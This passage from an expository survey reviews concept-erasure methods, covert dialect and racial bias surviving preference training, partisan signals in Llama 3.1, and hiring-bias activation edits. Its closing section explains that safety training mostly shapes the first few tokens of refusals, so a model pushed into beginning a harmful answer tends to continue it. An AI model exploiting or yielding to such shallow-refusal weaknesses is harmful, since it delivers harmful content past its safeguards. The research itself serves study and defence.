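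They also explained geometrically why INLP's classifiers tend to give a worse direction. INLP mostly used support vector machines, classifiers trained to find the widest gap between two groups, so the points along the edges of the groups determine the direction. The many interior points have little or no influence and may still be easy to separate after the projection. An average depends on every point, although a few extreme points can pull it away from where most of the group lies.

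On GloVe vectors, one mean projection worked about as well against linear classifiers as the 10 to 15 passes INLP needed. A nonlinear classifier was still right 81.6% of the time, and the neighbour correlation was still about 0.75.

INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, and it lowered scores on two of the three association tests more than mean projection did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by following mean projection with projections along random directions, so INLP's advantage on these tests probably did not come from removing more gender information.

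### LEACE and its theorem

The success of mean projection raises the question of whether equal averages are always enough. *LEACE* (2023), whose title abbreviates "least-squares concept erasure", proves that they are, and that nothing less will do:

*A set of vectors X linearly guards a concept Z if and only if every class of Z has the same mean vector.*

X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. A linear predictor multiplies X by fixed weights and adds a constant. A constant predictor gives the same answer for every X. Convex losses include the standard ones for training logistic regression and support vector machines.

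With a convex loss, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor if all the classes have the same mean vector. Convexity makes a linear predictor's average loss over a class at least as high as its loss on the class's mean. When the classes share a mean, the predictor therefore does no better than a constant predictor that always gives its output for that mean.

The proof in the other direction starts from the best constant predictor and gives the vector a small weight. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, some choice of that weight lowers the loss unless each class has the same mean as the rest of the data. So if the means differ, some linear predictor does better than every constant one.

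Many edits make the means equal, including replacing every vector with zeros. The method, also called LEACE, makes the edit that changes the vectors least, as measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula reads from right to left:

- μ is the mean of all the vectors, and subtracting it centres the data on zero.
- W is a whitening matrix. It stretches and squeezes the space until the data varies equally in every direction, which stops directions with a lot of unrelated variation from distorting the next step.
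- P keeps only the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the class labels. For a concept with two classes there is one such direction, the difference between the class means after whitening.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening. What comes out is the part of x that carries linear information about the concept, and the formula subtracts it from x.

For two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / w·d] d

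where d is the difference between the class means and w is the direction that the best least-squares classifier would use. LEACE measures how much of the concept a vector contains along w, as a classifier would, and then subtracts that amount along d. INLP uses w for both jobs, which leaves the means unequal. Mean projection uses d for both, which equalizes the means but moves the vectors further than necessary.

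In the two-number example, w is (4, 1) and d lies along (1, 1), so LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₂) − ((4x₁ + x₂)/5)(1, 1). A word at (3, −2), for example, moves to (1, −4). The average squared distance a word moves is 14.4 with LEACE, 18 with mean projection, and 28 with two passes of INLP, which sends every word to zero.

The guarantee strictly applies only to the data used to compute the means and covariances. On new data the class means will differ slightly, and a classifier may be able to exploit this.

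### What happened after refitting

*LEACE* reports a test on the same kind of BERT-encoded biographies. After erasure, logistic regression could identify gender no better than chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

Refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. This undid about two thirds of the earlier reduction in the gap, even though the vectors had not changed and gender was still linearly guarded.

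This doesn't contradict the theorem. Linear guardedness ensures that a linear score has the same average for women as for men across the whole dataset. The gap in true positive rates is between women and men within a profession, a comparison the theorem doesn't cover. The vectors of female and male surgeons can still differ on average if differences in other professions offset this one, and a classifier trained on the erased vectors may rely on that difference. The paper does not test this explanation. Still, anyone who measures the benefit of erasure before retraining the classifier may overestimate it, and developers often retrain the layers that use a representation.

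### Erasing a concept from every layer

Erasing a concept from one layer of a deep network may not stop the network from using it, since later layers can recompute it from what remains. *LEACE* therefore also introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. An edit at one layer changes the activations in all later layers, so the procedure fits the erasers in order. It fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the second layer, fits an eraser there, and so on. INLP removes too many dimensions to be used this way, and applying it at several layers makes a transformer produce gibberish.

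The paper tests scrubbing on parts of speech and measures the model's prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, scored 0.69, and deleting random directions at every layer did not change this. Scrubbing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised the score to 1.73, which is strong evidence that the model uses this information. An older eraser that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. Both erasers prevent linear classifiers from detecting the concept, so the older one presumably did more damage because it also deleted other information.

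This kind of damage can also mislead researchers about where a model uses a concept. Earlier researchers had used INLP to delete part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. *LEACE* repeated the experiment and found that INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, and its effect was mostly at layer 11. Alignment researchers later adopted some of these tools and applied similar projections to chatbots' refusals.

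The experiments all edit already trained models. *LEACE* also suggests scrubbing a concept during training, but notes that the model might then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

### Four points that a linear eraser leaves alone

In a simple example of a nonlinear encoding, one class has points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other has points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so by the theorem these points already guard the class perfectly against linear predictors. Logistic regression would assign every point a probability of one half. LEACE would change nothing, because the means are already equal. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so a nonlinear predictor that multiplies them can identify the class without error.

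The example also shows that the theorem limits convex loss but not accuracy. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three points. Assigning that point to the first class and the rest to the second is right three times out of four, even though no linear predictor can beat a constant on any convex loss. Researchers therefore still need to measure accuracy after erasure.

Real embeddings contain nonlinear traces too. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after RLACE had reduced linear classifiers to guessing on GloVe vectors, two nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy. The papers that introduced INLP and RLACE both recommend feeding the treated vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a neural network. A developer can follow this advice, but someone who publishes treated vectors cannot control how others use them.

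### Attempts at nonlinear erasure

One way to extend linear erasure is to apply it in a larger space. If the four points had a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, the class means would differ in that coordinate, and a linear eraser could find the difference. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies this idea to the game behind RLACE using kernels, functions that give the similarity of two vectors in a larger space without computing the extra coordinates. But the researcher has to choose the kernel in advance, and Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) note in *Shielded Representations* that the protection fails against other kinds of nonlinear classifiers, and even against the same kernel with different settings.

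Iskander and colleagues instead trained a neural network to recognize the concept and used it to edit the vectors. Let f(x) be the network's score for a vector, which is zero when the network can't tell which class the vector belongs to. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), moves each vector towards the nearest place where the score is zero:

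x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

It then trains a new network on the edited vectors and repeats the process. If f is linear, each edit is the same projection that INLP uses.

They tested each eraser on GloVe vectors with newly trained classifiers, one linear and one nonlinear:

| Eraser | Gender recovered by a linear classifier | Gender recovered by a nonlinear classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
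| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernel erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

IGBP did much better than the other methods against a nonlinear classifier of a different type from the networks it uses for erasure. But the classifier's 69.9% accuracy is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, and no theorem limits what other classifiers could recover. Like Elazar and Goldberg in 2018, IGBP's users can only find out what remains by training more classifiers.

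Even those checks can produce inconsistent results. The nonlinear classifier in the table is a support vector machine with a radial kernel, the type that Gonen and Goldberg used. In Iskander and colleagues' experiment, it recovered gender from INLP-treated vectors 94.4% of the time. But in 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues reported that the same type of classifier did no better than chance after INLP, while a small neural network reached 85.0%. The two support vector machine results may differ because of the number of passes or the classifiers' settings.

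*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can make a concept unrecoverable by any nonlinear classifier without destroying other information in the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data came about. Erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it, and a concept could be present in encrypted form. Someone with the key could read it, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, an erasure method without the key could not find it in any reasonable time. This is a worst-case argument and not a proof, and word embeddings do not encrypt gender. A method might still work well on ordinary data, but without a guarantee against every possible classifier.

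### Information that survives within a profession

A concept can also remain detectable to linear classifiers within a single group. When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP, they noted that gender might be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable among nurses. To reduce this problem, they trained each of INLP's classifiers on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

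He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the problem is often unavoidable. Suppose a task, such as predicting someone's profession, is statistically associated with a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and both have two values. Erasure can then make the attribute linearly unreadable across the whole dataset, or within each task group, but it can't do both unless it also destroys the linear information needed for the task.

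To see why, suppose 80 of 100 nurses and 20 of 100 surgeons are women. A score extracted from their vectors is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon, so it reveals nothing about gender beyond what the profession already suggests. Women average 0.8 and men 0.2, and global erasure has to make those averages equal. It could use gender information from elsewhere in the vectors to lower every woman's score by 0.6, so that both groups average 0.2. But female nurses would then score 0.4 and male nurses 1, so anyone who knew that a person was a nurse could tell the person's gender from the score, which wasn't possible with the original score.

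He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, which they converted to vectors with a model trained on X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. They scored classifiers by the probability of ranking a random X-ray with a tube above a random one without, where 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, a linear classifier for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest classifiers they tried still scored 0.771 on new X-rays, down from 0.870 before erasure. Erasure also lowered the score of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

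Most of that remaining information was nonlinear, since a linear classifier scored only 0.606 within diagnosis groups. The pattern was stronger in celebrity photographs, where He and colleagues erased attributes such as high cheekbones from the vectors of four image models. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

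They also proposed a variant of LEACE that equalizes the means within each task group rather than overall. For the X-rays, this restored the linear score for detecting a collapsed lung to 0.865. It did not make chest tubes harder to detect, as the strongest classifiers still scored 0.767 within diagnosis groups. The variant therefore preserves more useful information than LEACE but gives no better protection. The X-ray results come from a single pair of labels, and very few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung, so the eraser's estimates for that group were unreliable. In the photographs, the variant helped with the task mainly when the task and the attribute were strongly associated.

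Better erasers would not remove the conflict. For example, the task label and the attribute could be independent coin flips, with a vector that records only whether they match. No classifier, linear or not, could predict the attribute from the vector alone better than chance, but anyone who also knew the task label could determine the attribute exactly.

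## Chatbots that stopped voicing prejudice and kept acting on it

Concept erasure edits a model's representations directly, but chatbot developers usually rely on preference training, which rewards the answers people like. Because most people dislike bigoted answers, a model can learn to speak well of a group whenever a prompt names it. It may still discriminate when the group is only implied, as in Gonen and Goldberg's example of the résumé classifier. Researchers have since tested language models for both kinds of bias, calling it overt when the prompt names the group and covert when the prompt only implies it.

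### The same content in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics. In this test, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. If the content is the same, any difference in the judgements reflects attitudes to the speakers' groups. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets. Each tweet had one version in African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and one in Standardized American English (SAE). One pair starts "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

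They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The association between an adjective x and AAE is

q(x) = mean of log [P(x | AAE text) / P(x | SAE text)]

where the mean is over all the pairs. A positive score means that the adjective is more probable after AAE. A score of 0.1, for example, makes it about 11% more probable. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of tweets and translations, plus a second set of 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because in real life people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things. They averaged the scores over several prompts, since small changes of wording can affect a model's predictions. To measure overt bias, they used prompts that named the race instead of quoting a tweet.

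The adjectives came from studies in 1933, 1951 and 1969 that asked Americans to pick the traits most typical of various ethnic groups. When prompts named African Americans, the five adjectives GPT-4 linked with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When prompts contained tweets in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, covert stereotypes were closest to those people reported in 1933 and more negative than those in any of the human studies.

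Hofmann and colleagues tested language models on texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on texts with added noise. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could explain the results. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for the immediate future, also evoked the stereotypes by themselves.

### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

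Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was between 4% and 5% less probable after an AAE text. The occupations with the weakest links to AAE, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree, while those with the strongest links included cook, soldier and guard. Occupations with stronger links to AAE also tended to have less prestige, by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale for each 0.1 increase in the association score, although the score accounted for only 19% of the variation in prestige.

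They also gave the models hypothetical trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% of the time when it was in SAE. In another version, they told the models that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and asked them to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. The models chose death for 27.7% of AAE texts and 22.8% of SAE texts.

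A choice here means whichever of two words was more probable, after adjusting for how probable each was without the tweet. The tweets had nothing to do with crime, so they gave no legitimate reason to treat the two groups differently. But these tasks are much simpler than a real trial or hiring process, and the percentages do not estimate how often a deployed system would discriminate.

The pooled results also provide little evidence about the effect of preference training. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with human feedback. The others were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, older models that few people would call chatbots. The results show that language models can act on dialect, but measuring what preference training contributes requires comparing models with and without it.

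### What changed with size and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that larger models processed African American English better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. The group of largest models contained only GPT-3.5, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of human feedback in that group.

To test the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without such feedback. They measured the strength of a stereotype as the average association of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype minus that of the other adjectives. Favourability is the average rating of a model's top five adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

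| Measure | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | below 0.05 |
| Overt favourability | −0.221 | 1.047 | below 0.001 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | 0.6 |

The first favourability figure comes from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The journal version omits the minus sign, but the test statistic in both versions fits the negative figure.

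Some people have concluded from this comparison that human feedback left the covert bias in place, and others that it made the bias worse. The journal article's abstract says that such training exacerbates the discrepancy between covert and overt stereotypes. This is true, but nearly 90% of the increase in the gap in strength came from the improvement in overt stereotypes. The article's discussion says that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. The table does not establish that, since neither covert measure changed significantly and one improved slightly. The university's own summary, UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, says only that human monitoring had no impact on dialect bias.

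The evidence also doesn't establish that human feedback had "no impact" on covert stereotyping. Hofmann and colleagues used nine prompts per model, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from about −0.03 to 0.10 for the change in covert strength. The covert stereotype could therefore have become anywhere from 20% weaker to 60% stronger. Outsiders can't verify that human feedback was the only relevant difference between the two commercial models.

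Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) provide broader evidence that training reduces overt bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, they gave 77 models sentences to complete, such as ones beginning "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had only been pretrained, favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did. Because the prompts state the group relationship openly, the result is consistent with the improvement in overt stereotypes but doesn't address covert ones.

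It is also debatable whether human feedback hid a prejudice or never addressed it. Hofmann and colleagues write that it obscures racism that models maintain on a deeper level, which suggests that the training covers up a single prejudice. But they also call dialect prejudice fundamentally different from overt prejudice, and note that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally. The training may therefore have removed overt prejudice without targeting the covert kind. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) interprets the result cautiously, saying that alignment "may suppress explicit demographic cues" and leave linguistic proxies intact. A test for overt prejudice would miss the problem either way, but the explanations suggest different remedies. If the data lacks examples in AAE, adding some might help.

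The reward models that score answers during RLHF may make dialect prejudice harder to remove. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that these models matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American language than on texts in mainstream English. They also often scored the African American language texts lower than their mainstream counterparts, so training a chatbot with them could push it away from the dialect.

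More recent models still treat the dialects differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open, instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given a tweet beginning "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one in African American English. The models also labeled paired texts in the two dialects differently as positive or negative, in 15% to 53% of pairs depending on the model. These results show that differences persist in instruction-tuned models, but not whether the tuning increased them.

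### Word associations and the meaning of "black"

Other researchers have looked for covert bias by adapting psychology's Implicit Association Test, which was also the model for the embedding test that Gonen and Goldberg used. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed no bias on three existing benchmarks but did show bias when asked to associate words with social groups. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), scores on this test correlate with embedding-based measures of bias and predict the decisions that models make. The GPT-4 result shows that a model can appear unbiased on benchmarks and still make biased associations, but finding out where those associations came from would require a version of GPT-4 from before the training.

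In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a before-and-after comparison of Llama 3 70B, using the base and trained models that Meta has released. They wrote 9,232 prompts in two forms. In the implicit form, they asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would link "black" with the negative word 50% of the time. In the explicit form, they asked how far the model agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. An unbiased model would almost never agree.

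Explicit bias fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.13% in the trained model, while implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. This is the clearest evidence that training can increase bias on a covert measure. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the trained model reading "black" in an ambiguous prompt as a colour, which doesn't trigger its safeguards against racism.

The researchers tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the vector for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted it into another prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. They measured how much this raised the probability of each answer, then subtracted the rise for "race" from the rise for "color". A positive difference means the vector raised the probability of "color" more than that of "race". The difference was 0.188 in the trained model and −0.022 in the base model. When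 the prompts used names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model's figure was −0.345, so it could still represent race when the context made the racial meaning clear.

Sun and colleagues then made the trained 8B model represent race more strongly. They took activations for "black" and "white" from a prompt clearly about race and substituted them into the implicit prompts, which lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples in which the words referred to race lowered it to 42.4%. Both interventions worked better in early layers than in late layers. They made the answers less biased by adding racial information, which concept erasure would have removed.

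The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because one of the training examples says that corporate bias makes Black and White employees experience workplace policies differently. The model may therefore have learned to treat racial stereotypes with caution, in addition to learning what "black" means. Some versions also became less useful. After fine-tuning in all layers, the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, up from 0.7%.

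Another weakness of the proposed explanation is that it relies on safeguards that prevent biased answers once the model has recognized race. The trained 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, so its safeguards were evidently poor even when the subject was clear, unlike those of the 70B model in the main experiment.

It is also unclear how much the rise to 91.4% has to do with race. When the prompts said that the words were colours, the figure was similar, at 93.6%. When they used names instead, it dropped to 38.5%, which is below 50%, so the trained model linked negative words more often with white-sounding names. The training could have made the model read "black" as a colour and pair it with "revolver" for reasons unrelated to people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever its cause. By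 that standard, training made the bias worse, but the results for names do not show greater prejudice against Black people.

### Training the same model in different ways

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves, which avoided the problem of comparing finished commercial models. They applied DPO, a related method called ORPO, and RLOO, a form of RLHF, to the base version of Llama 3 8B. The main preference data was Anthropic's collection of judgements about which answers are more helpful and harmless. They measured bias before and after training with Hofmann and colleagues' matched-guise method.

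The base model associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. A graph of association against favourability was U-shaped, while an unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero. All three training methods left this pattern largely intact, though overt associations were easier to change.

Training for three passes through the data instead of one didn't flatten the curve, and neither did using two other preference datasets. Mistral 7B, another open model, began with a different pattern, which DPO also barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 instruction-following examples before DPO made the associations more resistant to change. In the matched setting, a trait's score shifted by an average of 0.175 without this step and 0.053 with it. Barnhart and colleagues say the fine-tuning calcified the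 model's biases.

They also tried to supply the missing data by using GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 of the preference examples into AAE. Training on these moved associations somewhat further towards AAE than training on a mixture of translated and original examples, but the overall pattern remained. The translated examples still concerned general helpfulness and harmlessness, not judging two speakers equally, so the experiment does not rule out that examples of equal judgment would work.

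Meta's own version of Llama 3 8B, which had been trained much more extensively, came closest to a flat line in the matched setting. But its line was below zero, meaning it linked almost all traits more strongly with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as replacing one set of biases with another.

These experiments mostly support the claim that covert bias remained. An earlier workshop abstract for *Aligning to What?* said that in most cases RLHF had worsened both kinds of bias or left them relatively unchanged. The abstract of the 2025 version omits the claim of worsening, and its conclusion reports only marginal changes, with amplification "in some cases". The training was also limited, because Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They acknowledge that nobody should expect general harmlessness data to fix covert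 bias completely. Their results are evidence against relying on ordinary preference training to remove dialect bias, but a developer who set out to remove it might do better.

### A partisan axis in Llama 3.1 8B

Studies of a model's outputs can't show what happened inside it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the activations of the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, studying political partisanship instead of race. Meta trained this model with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (which keeps the best of several sampled answers) and DPO, but not reinforcement learning.

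Tam started with a linear probe that separates Republican from Democratic text. The probe was fitted to the trained model's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of 32, it ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. Its weights define a direction ω, and the partisan score of an activation vector h is h·ω, with positive scores on the Republican side. Tam then scored 84 prompts in both models, some political, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and others not, such as one about cooking a steak.

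The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and the trained model's from −0.011 to 0.388. Each range depends on two extreme prompts, but the standard deviation also fell by more than two thirds, from 0.235 to 0.07. Given a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, the base model continued in the Foundation's own voice, while the trained model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

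As Tam explains in a footnote, the comparison is seriously limited because the probe learned ω from the trained model only, and the same direction may mean something else in the base model. For example, the first number in a vector might encode party in the trained model but formality in the base model. Measuring that number in both models would then compare how much the prompts varied in formality before training with how much they varied in party afterwards, and a narrower range would not show whether training had reduced partisanship. Tam points out that the base model's continuations often fit its scores, but agrees that a probe trained on the base model would be needed to establish that the scores measure partisanship. The drop from 1.753 to 0.4 is therefore weak evidence that training compressed a partisan signal.

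The probe's accuracy on tweets is better evidence because it shows, without relying on the base model, that the trained model's activations still distinguish the parties. But a politically neutral chatbot also needs to recognize partisan language, if only to answer questions about it, so having this information is not in itself a bias.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Tam read the tweets that activated the most informative features and identified five features that corresponded to political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These five were active on some prompts in the base model but on none of the 84 prompts in the trained model.

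This doesn't mean the training deleted them. The trained model used far fewer features overall, 244 compared with 706, and on average only about 28% of active features were the same in both models. Part of the difference may come from how the trained model processes prompts and prepares replies in general, not from anything specific to politics.

Tam tested causation by adding features to the models' activations while they were writing. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the trained model described them neutrally. Tam concludes that training severed the causal connection between partisan structure and output. But a companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), reports that amplifying or removing the component along the whole partisan axis changes the trained model's output. At the highest strength in *The Neutral Mask*,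 a single feature moved the partisan score by at most 1.46, while an equally strong push along the whole axis moved it by 12. Training may therefore have weakened the connection without severing it. Each push moved both models' scores by the same amount, but this isn't evidence about the connection, because adding a vector to h changes h·ω by a fixed amount in any model.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that training only hides existing bias. On a scale built from American survey questions, the base versions of three models scored near the political centre, and the trained versions scored close to the benchmark for strong Democrats. In this test, training appears to have added or amplified a political lean. Tam suggests that such results depend on the format, because survey questions force a model to pick a side, while open-ended prompts let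 it list arguments for both. A model could therefore write balanced essays and still favour one side when it has to choose.

### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a task closer to the one that worried Gonen and Goldberg. The models decided which job applicants to interview, using résumés that differed only in details suggesting race or gender. Earlier studies had found that telling models not to discriminate could largely eliminate bias on such tasks. Karvonen and Marks kept that instruction but added realistic context, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups.

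Karvonen and Marks, who signalled race with names or colleges, found a bias that consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Sun and colleagues' trained model also linked negative words less often with Black-sounding names. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite with dialect, so covert tests do not all reveal the same old prejudice after training. Dialect may evoke different associations from names or colleges, or training may have overcorrected for the signals that developers commonly test.

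Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with membership in an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White university (Georgetown or Emory). These affiliations alone were enough to cause bias, although a college can also signal prestige or region. When the models explained their reasoning before deciding, their justifications sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

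Their remedy is a descendant of the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word embeddings. At each layer, they calculated the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as texts about Black and White people, adjusted it for how much each number normally varies, and scaled it to length 1. With u as this direction, they changed each activation vector v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

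where b is halfway between the two groups' average components along u. If b were zero, this would be ordinary projection. They chose the midpoint because setting the component to zero badly damaged some models, particularly Gemma-3.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. Although the directions came from a separate, synthetic dataset, the edit still worked on real résumés and on bias caused by college affiliations. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. The method requires access to a model's activations, so outside users can apply it to open models but not to commercial models they can only prompt.

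This result is good evidence that changing a model's representations can reduce discrimination more reliably than telling the model not to discriminate. It also shows that a linear edit can have a large effect on decisions, although RLACE's did not in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with professions. But equal interview rates do not show that race can no longer be recovered from the edited activations. The edit also does not change the weights, so it has to be applied every time the model is used.

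Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by neutralizing information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding that information. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the hiring experiments, models used cues about race to make decisions, so neutralizing those cues helped. In the word-association experiments, the trained model interpreted "black" as a colour. Making it recognize race helped because it could then respond more carefully.

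## Safety training that changes little inside the model

Tam presented the political results for Llama 3.1 8B as one case of a wider pattern, in which safety training changes a model's behaviour superficially and leaves its underlying abilities intact. Tam cited earlier experiments on refusals, toxic language and deception, and suggested that they agree because of a general property of current training methods. But those experiments measured different things. Training can be shallow because it mostly changes the first words of an answer, changes only a few components of the network, or changes each weight very little. A model could fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

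### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which formats to use with people. They had trained a pretrained model to follow instructions well using 1,000 examples. Other researchers got similar results by training a set of parameters less than 1% the size of the model, or by writing a careful prompt without changing the weights.

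Critics pointed out that on many tasks a model keeps improving through a great deal of further training, which is hard to explain if it already had the ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of this dispute on vague terms and offer a definition:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

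The hypothesis then says that many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of programs they could build, which gives an upper limit. They tested mathematics problems, translation and instruction following. On some of these, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. But getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and further training shortened the necessary program by several orders of magnitude. On this measure, further training does a lot, because it makes an existing ability far easier to reach.

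The same measure could distinguish suppression from removal. If safety training has only suppressed an ability, a short program will bring it back. The hypothesis doesn't settle whether the ability was only suppressed, because a small change can also destroy abilities. For example, a one-line program that sets every weight to zero contains almost no information, but it deletes everything the model knows. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises a different objection, that the early studies showed superficial methods can align a model to some degree but didn't show how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

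### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, continues with probability 0.8. The probability that it does both is 0.4. Training can reduce this to 0.0008 by lowering only the first probability, to 0.001. The model now looks safe, but if anything causes it to begin the harmful answer, it will still continue with probability 0.8.

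*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. The researchers gave models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as harmful. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, which had received no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions.

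This shows that changing the opening would be enough to make a model look safe, but not that safety training does only that. To check, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models' predictions at each position of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_trained(v) log [P_trained(v) / P_base(v)]

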